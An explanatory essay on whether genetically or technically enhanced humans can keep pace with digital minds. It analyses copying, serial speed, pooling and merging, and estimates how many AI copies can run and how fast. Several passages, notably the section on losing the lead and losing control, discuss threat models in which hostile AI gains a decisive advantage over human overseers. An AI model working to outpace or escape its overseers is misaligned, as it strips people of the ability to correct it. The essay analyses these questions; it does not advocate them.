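# Copying, Speed and Parallel Scaling: Can Enhanced Humans Keep Up with Digital Minds?

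## What is the argument that enhanced humans only postpone their irrelevance?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) distinguishes two kinds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. An upload is a reproduction of a particular human brain in software, made by a process often called whole brain emulation. Nobody has made an upload, but trained AI systems exist, and calling them minds here does not imply that they are or are not conscious. Enhancement means raising the cognitive ability of biological humans by genetic, medical or technical means, such as gene editing, drugs or brain-computer implants.

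Several writers argue that enhancement cannot keep humans level with digital minds for long. Enhanced people might be very clever, they grant, but an individual's intelligence does not make up for the advantages of software. Its owners can copy it, run it faster, set many copies to work at once and let them share what they learn. On this view, enhanced humans might lead for some years or decades and then become irrelevant, meaning that their thinking would add little to what digital minds produce anyway. Those who hold this view often also conclude that people would lose control of the digital minds, but that conclusion needs a separate premise.

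### Four advantages of software

Present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on stored numbers called weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can start a second worker with exactly the skills of the first, and many such copies, or instances, can run from the same file. A town that needs another dentist has to attract one from elsewhere or wait for a child to grow up and qualify. Sotala puts that wait at nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades before productive work, with an average cost in the United States of 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over the first 18 years. The expense of an extra digital worker is the use of the hardware. Copying therefore makes parallel scaling, which means adding more minds that work at the same time, much quicker than hiring.

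Serial speed is how fast one mind completes steps that must follow one another. Ten cooks finish a cake hardly any sooner than one, because the mixing has to come before the baking and the baking before the icing. But a cook who works twice as fast finishes the mixing and icing in half the time. Sotala calculates that a mind running just 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month every year.

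Pooling means that copies share findings through messages, files or logs while staying separate. Nurses do this at the end of a shift. The next nurse reads in the log that a patient slept badly, but she does not acquire her colleague's knack for finding a vein. Merging would give her the knack as well, because it combines what separate copies have learned into one set of weights. Human life has no real counterpart. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the abstract of a talk by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of different datasets and then average the changes in their weights. People have to teach each other instead, which Hinton called slow and painful. He was explaining how chatbots come to know so much, so his example concerns training. Merging what copies have each learned on the job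 would be a further step.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined something between pooling and merging in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. In it, a billion copies of a program periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. The copies must store their memories in a standard format, which the first uploads would not have.

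### Faster, more, or better

None of the four advantages requires a digital mind to think better than a person. The quality of a mind's intelligence is how good its thinking is, regardless of its speed or how many such minds there are. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes from a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his classification of superintelligence, which separates quality from speed and number. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, and Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry based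 on the book, define it as also being at least as fast as a typical human mind.

The reading-group notes give the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The notes also point out that more speed and more people are not interchangeable. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

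Serial speed belongs to Bostrom's first form, and copying and pooling belong to his second. Merging fits less neatly, because a single set of weights that holds the lessons of a thousand copies is one mind that knows more. Merging still seems distinct from quality, since a mind can absorb a library without reasoning any better about its contents. Enhancement aims almost entirely at quality. The argument therefore pits better brains against more numerous and faster digital minds, and nothing stops those minds from improving in quality too.

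Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. In his terms, the three differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at now, but have the same indirect reach. A large, fast population of digital minds of only human quality could do the research that produces better minds. Brilliant humans could do that research too, but their most obvious route to greater numbers and speed is to build digital minds.

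### From Sotala's survey to Danaher's thesis

Before Bostrom's list, Sotala's survey sorted the possible advantages of digital minds into four categories. Hardware advantages come from greater processing power, which could make a mind faster or let it consider more at once. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's access to its own code, which could let it improve its algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, or change its motivation so that it never tires of the work. Co-operative advantages include copying, co-operation without conflicts of interest, better communication and the transfer of skills between minds. The last category, human handicaps, consists of the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack. Under this scheme, serial speed is a hardware advantage, while copying, pooling and merging are co-operative advantages.

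Sotala did not claim that these advantages were large or certain. Hardware has to keep improving, copying needs enough machines to run the copies, and nearly everything else depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. He also gave a reason to doubt that parallel hardware makes a mind faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If nine-tenths of the task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under ten times faster, because the last tenth still has to run step by step. Sotala replied that people tend to use extra processors on bigger problems, where the parallel part grows while the serial part stays about the same.

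The survey also covered more than intelligence. Sotala counted as an advantage anything that adds to a mind's "optimization power", its general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as reasoning. The philosopher John Danaher took this up in a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried in February 2013. He gave the name Decisive Advantage Thesis to the underlying claim that future AI systems could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. He used three of Sotala's categories and left out human biases.

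Danaher cared about the thesis because two larger arguments rest on it. One is the intelligence explosion, in which machines that are better than people at designing machines go on to design still better ones. The other is that an AI with hostile goals would be a catastrophe, which follows only if the AI is far more powerful than its opponents. An unfriendly machine with ordinary human abilities would be no worse than an unfriendly human. He judged the case for the thesis reasonably strong but incomplete, because the advantages must also be of the right kind to produce an explosion or a catastrophe. He had a smaller doubt that the machines would co-operate perfectly, since self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine and even ant colonies have some conflict.

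His demand for the right kind of advantage also applies to the claim about enhancement. Its defenders need to show that digital minds are more numerous and faster, and also explain what those advantages are good for.

### The argument in steps

No one writer lays the argument out in exactly this form, but it is a fair reconstruction of what they share.

1. Digital minds have four advantages: people can copy them and run them at higher serial speed, and the copies can pool and merge what they learn.
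2. Enhancement improves single brains but barely changes how many brains there are, how fast they run or how they communicate.
3. The output of intellectual work grows with the number and the speed of the minds that do it.
4. Therefore any lead that enhanced humans hold over digital minds is temporary.

The third step rests on the unstated condition that digital minds have come close enough to human quality in the work at issue. A million copies of a mind that cannot follow a proof could not do the work of one mathematician. How close they must come depends on the kind of work.

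The second premise looks solid for speed, because enhanced neurons would still be neurons. It is shakier on numbers, because people already work in groups. James Bach, whose 2010 paper Sotala discussed, argued that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would only give them more of the same. Sotala replied that an organisation can gain parallel speed by adding people but can never gain serial speed, and that organisations become less efficient and easier for small interest groups to capture as they grow. So humans do have a version of the collective advantage, but a poor one. A person who uploaded would escape the premise, but only by becoming a digital mind.

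The third premise is the most open to dispute. Economists who model research account for duplicated effort with an exponent, λ, called the stepping-on-toes parameter. The speed of research is proportional to the amount of parallel effort raised to the power λ. A hundred times as many researchers make research a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. The premise holds for any positive λ, but the human lead lasts longer when λ is low.

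One commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion concluded that, to a first approximation, adding more scientists now accomplishes nothing. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, described publishing a simple experiment and then finding that every later one had to be much harder. The physicist also asked whether anyone really believed that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

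That last question seems to me... 

the hardest one for the commenter to get around. Lists of great advances are also a crude measure, since whoever compiles them tends to pick the top layer of each period and leave out the work underneath. And his complaint, that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce, concerns numbers much more than speed. If every scientist ran ten times as fast, the reading would speed up along with the writing.

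Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is modest. "Temporary" covers a lead of six months and a lead of a century.

### Two statements of the view

*Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces most of the weaknesses of biology to diffusion, the passive drift of molecules and ions. Chemical messengers take 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross the gap between two neurons, and a signal travels along a nerve fibre at about 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than along a wire. The writer is sympathetic to enhancement, having spent a good deal of time on the idea of genetically engineering people to be smarter, healthier and more caring, and thinks it could probably raise IQ into the low or mid 200s. But AI that can produce a new generation of itself in weeks or months would rapidly overtake even people with an IQ of 250,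 so on this argument biological brains win in the long run only if nobody builds AGI.

The figure of 250 deserves some caution. IQ tests set the average at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, so 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and nobody at that level exists to be tested. The writer conceded in the comments that the simple genetic model behind the estimate must stop being accurate somewhere above the present human range.

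Copying may matter more than diffusion. One commenter objected that diffusion is fast enough over the tiny distances inside tissue, and that current AI models work because they are data that people can copy. The post's last step supports him, because weeks or months per generation describes how quickly developers can replace a model, which has little to do with slow nerve signals. Another commenter thought people with an IQ of 250 could redesign the neuron itself, which would undercut the second premise, but expected the whole project to take at least 100 years.

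In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. A page in the book's online supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI*, opens with "No." They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T car. They write that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but that it would not arrive before the racing car or at around the same time, even if its builders had a head start of two to twenty years.

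The analogy illustrates a claim about timing but doesn't prove it. Their argument about brain-computer interfaces has more substance. People can already take in information from the internet efficiently by looking at a screen. To do better, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills in just the right way, and scientists are far from knowing the brain's "data format". If they began to work it out, AI researchers might be able to use the partial knowledge before biologists could. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million.

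In *How smart could a superintelligence get*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list speed, copying and the trading of experiences as advantages machines could have even without improvements in the quality of their thinking. They suggest that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware, but this is a claim about what physics allows. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also cautions that a chip's speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI running on it thinks.

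### Losing the lead and losing control

Suppose the argument succeeds and digital minds out-produce enhanced humans in research. It does not follow that humans can no longer supervise them. Oversight means watching what AI systems do, with the power to correct or stop them, and it draws on two other activities. Verification is checking whether a finished piece of work is correct or acceptable. Judgment is choosing what to pursue and weighing evidence where no mechanical check exists. To get from lost output to lost oversight, the argument needs another premise:

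5. Overseers must match what they oversee in number, speed or output.

Stated this simply, the premise is false in much of ordinary life. A building inspector can inspect a block of flats she couldn't build, and a handful of auditors can examine a company with thousands of employees. But the builders think at the same speed as the inspector and mostly expect to pass. The premise is much more plausible when the supervised party has its own goals and works against the supervisor. Yudkowsky and Soares have this case in mind when they argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they defeated.

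A commenter on the diffusion post argued that serial speed alone is more than enough to put digital minds ahead, and he expected only a few calendar years between the first AGIs and AI civilisations that are ancient by their own clocks. But he thought that with alignment, meaning whatever makes switching on an AI a good idea, "even biological brains don't have to be competitive." Another commenter agreed, provided alignment also covers misuse, since an AI that faithfully serves one person can still endanger everyone else.

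This changes what enhancement is for. The first commenter valued it as a way to solve alignment or get people to agree on a ban on building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic but reach a similar conclusion. They call the whole project of keeping up with AI doomed, but write that humanity should be augmenting humans anyway, because smarter people might find a way out of the problem. They add that augmentation is no substitute for a halt to AI research and development.

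## How many copies of an AI can run, and how fast can each one think?

Today's leading AI systems are built mainly on language models. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write text, the hardware runs the text so far through the model's weights, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It writes a command for another program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Both the number of copies and their speed therefore depend on how many tokens per second the available chips can generate. The operator can divide those tokens among many slow copies or a few fast ones.

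### What a copy consists of

A running copy of an AI consists of weights, instructions and a working context. The weights are the same in every copy. The instructions are text at the start of a session, so one copy might be instructed to look for errors in a proof and another to write a press release. The working context is everything the session has read and written so far. The chips keep partial results about that text in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every token.

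A model's weights take up far more memory than a single session does. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A session with 8,000 tokens of context adds about 0.28 gigabytes, and hundreds of sessions can share one stored set of weights. An operator can therefore start another copy on a machine that already holds the model by opening another session, without duplicating the weights.

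An operator can also copy an agent's context. If an agent has spent the morning learning its way around a large program, ten copies of its session would all start the afternoon with what it learned. They would also inherit its misunderstandings, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors even without a shared context.

Once the developer has paid for training, token prices give a rough idea of what an extra copy costs. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second nonstop would produce 4.3 million a day, which would cost about $260 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $52 with Kimi K2.6. The actual cost would depend heavily on how much the copy had to read.

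### Counting copies from a training run

A developer that has just trained a model has the use of the chips that trained it, and can run copies on them. Call the number of weights *P* and the number of tokens in the training text *D*. Passing one token through the model takes about 2*P* operations, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a second pass, in which the chips work out how to adjust every weight, and this costs about twice as much as the first. Training therefore takes about 6*PD* operations in all, while generating a token takes only 2*P*. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and *P* then stands for that part.)

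If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*PD*/*T* operations a second. A copy that writes *s* tokens a second needs 2*Ps*. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of copies:

copies = (6*PD*/*T*) ÷ (2*Ps*) = 3*D*/(*T* × *s*)

The size of the model cancels out because a model with twice as many weights needs twice as many operations both to train and to run. If *D* is 20 trillion tokens, *T* is 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and *s* is 50 tokens a second, the chips could generate about 6.9 million tokens a second, enough for about 140,000 copies. Doubling the speed of each copy would halve the number of copies.

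A forum post, *How large of an army could you make*, started from the same idea but counted years of human-level work instead of tokens. It divided the computation used in training by the computation one copy would need for a year of work, then by the number of days training took. This gave the years of work all the copies could do per day. Using projections for hardware and spending, the post estimated that the training chips alone could run roughly a million copies in 2050, each at 100 times human speed.

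The weak point of the post's estimate is the number of operations it assumes for one second of human-level thought. The post used 10¹⁷, but noted that the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky had used 10¹⁴ for his own estimate. That difference alone changes the number of copies a thousandfold. The token formula avoids this problem because it counts copies of a model that somebody has already trained, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how much human work each copy can replace.

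### Why generation uses chips less efficiently

Chips perform fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they train a model, and the formula ignores this difference. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so each time the chips load a weight from memory they can apply it to thousands of tokens. In generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to load the weights again at every step and do little arithmetic with them each time. Generation speed is therefore usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors.

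Operators get round this by batching, which means generating the next token for many sessions at once, so that one load of the weights serves them all. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. Loading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, however many sessions share them, but each session also has its own context to load. With 8,000 tokens of context, a batch of about 870 sessions keeps the processors as busy as the memory. With 25,000 tokens, it takes only 130 sessions. In either case, adding more sessions beyond that point slows each one down without increasing total output.

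Chips run models more slowly than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, with 5 milliseconds of overhead per token.

Long contexts make a bigger difference than any of this. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could together have generated 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, about the length of a novel, they could have generated 500 million, a fortieth as many. If the training chips in the example slowed by the same factor, they could run about 3,500 copies with long contexts, compared with 140,000 with short ones. The loss is probably smaller for an agent whose context stays in memory between steps, because the chips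 don't have to process it again, although they must still load it for every token.

Three things raise the number again. Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass, and Epoch AI thinks this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Chips can also generate text using lower-precision numbers than they use for training, which is faster. And much of modern training consists of the model generating its own attempts at problems, so a developer may own more chips than 6*PD* implies. Even so, for agents doing long, complicated work, 140,000 seems to be in the upper part of a range that starts in the thousands.

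### How many run now

Anthropic published a count of its own agents in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports over 30,000. This is within the range from the formula, but the agreement may be partly luck, because Anthropic's chips also serve its customers and the count covers only one platform.

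A running agent may not be generating any tokens. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision at least every 80 seconds or so on average. An agent generating 50 tokens a second could write 4,000 tokens in that time. Between actions, some agents were presumably thinking at length and others were waiting for a program to finish.

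The worldwide numbers are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run between 14 million and 570 million sessions at once at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed it assumes users want. Those chips made up only about 40% of the world's supply of AI computing power. For comparison, there are about 30 million human software engineers. Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold each year, or more than a hundredfold in four years. No enhancement programme could increase the number of scientists nearly that fast.

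But much of that capacity already has other uses. Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. It thinks a shortage is likely soon, especially for agents with long contexts. A developer that wants a million copies for its own research has to take chips away from paying customers. It may also prefer a larger model, which would mean fewer copies on the same chips.

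### Neurons and processor clocks

A simple comparison of chip clock speeds with neuron firing rates suggests that digital minds should be millions of times faster than people. Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of chip for AI, runs at about a billion clock cycles a second, which is ten million times the top neuron rate. Yudkowsky used this comparison in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, according to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

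*How large of an army could you make* gives a more careful estimate for uploads. If a signal takes half a millisecond to cross from one neuron to the next, at most about 2,000 crossings can happen in sequence each second. If each crossing counts as 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs 2,000 to 200,000 sequential operations per second. A fast processor core can perform about 12 billion, so an upload could run at 60,000 to 6 million times the speed of the original brain, although the post notes that memory and network delays would reduce this.

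The AI researcher Ege Erdil objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip does nothing useful in a single tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data takes about 30 ticks from the nearest store on the chip and 200 to 350 ticks from the next nearest. The basic operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a grid of weights with the numbers that represent the text. Including all the delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

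A typical language model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can write 50 tokens a second. Erdil considered this fairly close to human reading speed. The chip can work on many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which allows more copies to run but doesn't make any of them faster.

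Erdil also compared total capacity. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, similar to Nvidia's H100 chip, but uses 20 watts compared with the chip's 700. A leading language model of the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a brain's worth of computation could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that models did not yet think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

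That second argument is weaker than the first. The 10¹⁵ figure estimates the brain's internal activity, and as one commenter objected, some other process might produce the same thoughts with far less arithmetic. The figure of 50 tokens a second also depends on how much efficiency an operator will give up. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows more than 1,000 tokens a second. To approach that speed, an operator would have to split a large model into small pieces across many chips and leave most of the chips' capacity idle. Few customers would have paid for that in early 2024, when he was writing.

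### Could specialised hardware remove the limit?

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied that a chip could have dedicated wiring for every connection, as the brain does. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion weights, it would need 175 billion small multiplying circuits. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 564,000, so the design would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The design could run one or two million times as fast as a brain.

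Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit how fast this could run, because a single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres and a signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times a second. The layers would also still have to run in order. The engineer then proposed spreading the work over roughly 10,000 separate chips, each with its own clock, connected by optical links. But he explained that nobody was likely to do this soon, because slower hardware shared by many users earns far more money, and the models of the time would have gone badly wrong within minutes anyway, so extra speed was worth little.

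Another commenter based an argument on power density. A modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, while a brain gives off about a hundredth of a watt in the same volume. Engineers can usually turn extra power into higher speed, so whoever works out how to run the brain's important computations on silicon should be able to run them much faster. This is decent evidence about what physics permits, but it doesn't show when anyone will do it.

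Some of the disagreement was about what thinking faster means. One commenter noted that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what an average programmer writes. Erdil replied that the comparison has to account for quality. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. He also cited the chess programs of 1997, which could match the best players on an ordinary computer only with far more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach Garry Kasparov's level at normal speed. A machine can reach human quality while it is still slower than a human, and an AI that solves hard problems by long searches might remain at that stage for a while.

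Gwern's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ten ways to cut the delay. Developers can change the model by training it to reason in fewer words, removing weights it hardly uses, or fusing several layers into one. Engineers could also change the hardware by running chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, or by building one model's weights permanently into the circuits. Gwern started with a model with 70 billion weights that already wrote 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips and finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds. He thought the task might take about 10 milliseconds with every improvement combined.

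Gwern's figure is a guess about what is possible, and he doubted that anyone would need whole programs that quickly. His main point was that human speed isn't a natural limit for a mind of human quality. The system that produced 1,500 tokens a second is better evidence that 50 isn't a ceiling, because it was already running.

### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains what limits speed in practice by splitting the time for each token into four parts: arithmetic, loading data from memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays that occur however little data is involved. The fixed delays are critical because chips that share the work of a layer have to combine their results before they go on. On a machine with H100 chips, this takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If each of Erdil's 200 multiplications ended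 with such an exchange, the exchanges alone would take 6 milliseconds per token, which would cap the speed at about 170 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic was.

Without fixed delays, an operator could keep spreading a model over more chips and quadruple its speed for each doubling of the cost per token. With them, Epoch AI found two rough rules for models that use all their weights for every token:

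- Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.
- Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so memory eight times as fast only doubles the speed.

These rules conflict with a hopeful passage in *How large of an army could you make*. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, needs only about 19,000 sequential operations per token, and the post calculates that a model 10,000 times larger would need only about 4,000 more. It infers that models could grow enormously and stay extremely fast, with a caveat about limited knowledge of the engineering. Under Epoch AI's first rule, the larger model would run 100 times slower than Chinchilla on the same chips. The rule is approximate and nobody has tested it over such a range, but it includes delays that the operation count leaves out.

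Running each copy faster also means running fewer copies. If the GB200 rack reached its full specifications, it could run 870 sessions with short contexts at about 770 tokens a second each, or about 670,000 in total. With only 87 sessions, each would get about 1,100 tokens a second, but total output would fall to about 95,000. The operator would give up nine-tenths of the copies to make the rest 40% faster, because loading the weights takes just as long for a small batch. Running 8,700 sessions would slow each to about 77 tokens a second and leave the total at about 670,000. Real speeds are well below these, but operators face the same kind of choice.

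### Serving speeds in late 2026

Several companies now charge more for faster models. Er (2026) announced in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that Cerebras hardware was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. She said this was 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second. These comparisons come from a vendor and may favor its product, but even if they do, a leading model now runs at many times the speed that Erdil calculated.

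Cerebras gets this speed by avoiding the memory problem. Its processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so the weights stay beside the circuits that use them. This is expensive for large models, since the weights of a model as large as Kimi K2.6 would alone fill about a dozen wafers.

Ordinary GPUs can also run models in a fast mode. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* reports Nvidia's claim that GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs at up to eight times the speed of the standard service on its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. Nvidia didn't disclose how many chips this takes. In a joint announcement with Nvidia, Cerebras described a system in which GPUs process the prompt and wafer-sized chips generate the reply. Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud* reports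 a target of up to 3,000 tokens a second for a similar combination, with the first data centre due later in 2026.

### Is 30 times human speed a fair assumption?

Forecasts of rapid AI progress often assume that digital minds will think about 30 times as fast as people. Comparing writing speeds gives the same figure. Erdil converts 50 tokens a second into about 20 words a second, or 1,200 a minute, while an average person types about 40 words a minute. Epoch AI says developers once treated 10 tokens a second as human reading speed, which would make the same model only five times as fast as a human reader. The table applies both comparisons to the speeds above.

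| Tokens a second | System | Compared with reading | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Erdil's calculation | 5 times | 30 times |
| 68 | Claude Fable 5 | 7 times | 40 times |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 15 times | 90 times |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 75 times | 450 times |
| 3,000 | Cerebras and Gimlet Labs, planned | 300 times | 1,800 times |

By either measure, the fastest services of late 2026 are well past 30. Neither measure quite fits the forecasts, though, because people do much of their thinking when they aren't reading or typing. A better test is how long a person and an AI each take to finish the same work to the same standard.

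To work 30 times as fast as an analyst, a model has to finish a five-hour memo in ten minutes. In that time it can write 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, or 450,000 at 750, including both its reasoning and the memo. The assumption of a 30-fold speedup therefore holds if the model can do the job at all and its reasoning fits within that allowance. Models that reason at length can use a great many tokens on a hard problem, so they have little room for false starts at 50 tokens a second but plenty on the faster services.

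Waiting can more easily make the calculation wrong. If the analyst spends more than ten of those 300 minutes waiting for something a faster mind can't speed up, such as a slow database or a colleague's reply, the model can't reach 30 times her speed however quickly it writes. Er reports results suggesting that completing a task speeds up less than writing does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast wrote 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 but finished only 7 times as fast. That difference may arise because the two models wrote different amounts. On GDP-Val, a test of professional tasks, the fast service finished 5.6 times as fast as the ordinary version of the same model.

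Part of the factor of 30 could also come from longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a digital mind that never stopped would need to work only about seven times as fast as a person to do 30 weeks of work in one.

Thirty times is therefore a reasonable assumption for writing and routine thinking, and perhaps too low. It is plausible for difficult work from start to finish, but the speeds alone cannot establish it. A forecaster also has to choose the speed and the number of copies together. The 140,000 copies in the earlier example each ran at 50 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, the same chips would run about 9,300 copies at most, and probably fewer, since small batches waste capacity.

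## Can what separate copies learn be pooled and merged?

Copies of a model start out identical but diverge as soon as they begin work. If a thousand copies each spend a week with a different customer, the group learns about a thousand customers, but each copy learns about only one. What one copy learns helps the other 999 only if there is some way to pass it on.

People pool what they learn by teaching each other. An experienced surgeon can't copy her skill at tying knots into a trainee's brain, so she has to describe and demonstrate the technique, and he has to develop his own version of it through practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AIs, notes that this takes years and in many cases decades. He suggests that top achievers in many fields are getting older because there is more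 to learn before they reach the frontier.

Digital minds can pool what they know through language, as humans do. Developers can also train one model on another's outputs (distillation) or combine the weights of several models (merging).

### Sharing messages and logs

To pool a finding, one copy writes it in a message or a shared file, and another copy loads the text into its context. The text then influences everything the second copy writes in that session. The copy's weights don't change, so the knowledge disappears when the session ends, and every new session has to read the file again. If a thousand copies each write a 500-token report every day, the reports come to half a million tokens a day, or about four novels. Somebody has to summarise them, and the summaries will omit some of what the copies found.

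Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this loss with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything an agent has read and worked out so far, and *M* the message it writes from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. An agent that sees only the message therefore can't, even at its best, beat an ideal agent that sees the whole context.

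Real agents fall short of that ideal because language models use a context less well as it gets longer or fills with irrelevant material. Tran and Kiela accept that a team could do better than a single agent in such cases. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have had all of *C*. But none of the thousand copies with a thousand customers has seen everything, so for them an incomplete message is much better than none.

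### When a team beats a single agent

Tran and Kiela tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each team the same number of reasoning tokens as a single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, teams did better than the single agent, but neither had enough tokens to reason usefully.

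Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broader comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, also keeping the computing budget equal. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. On average, teams scored 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied enormously with the kind of work.

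| Kind of work | Single agent's score | Teams' scores relative to the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

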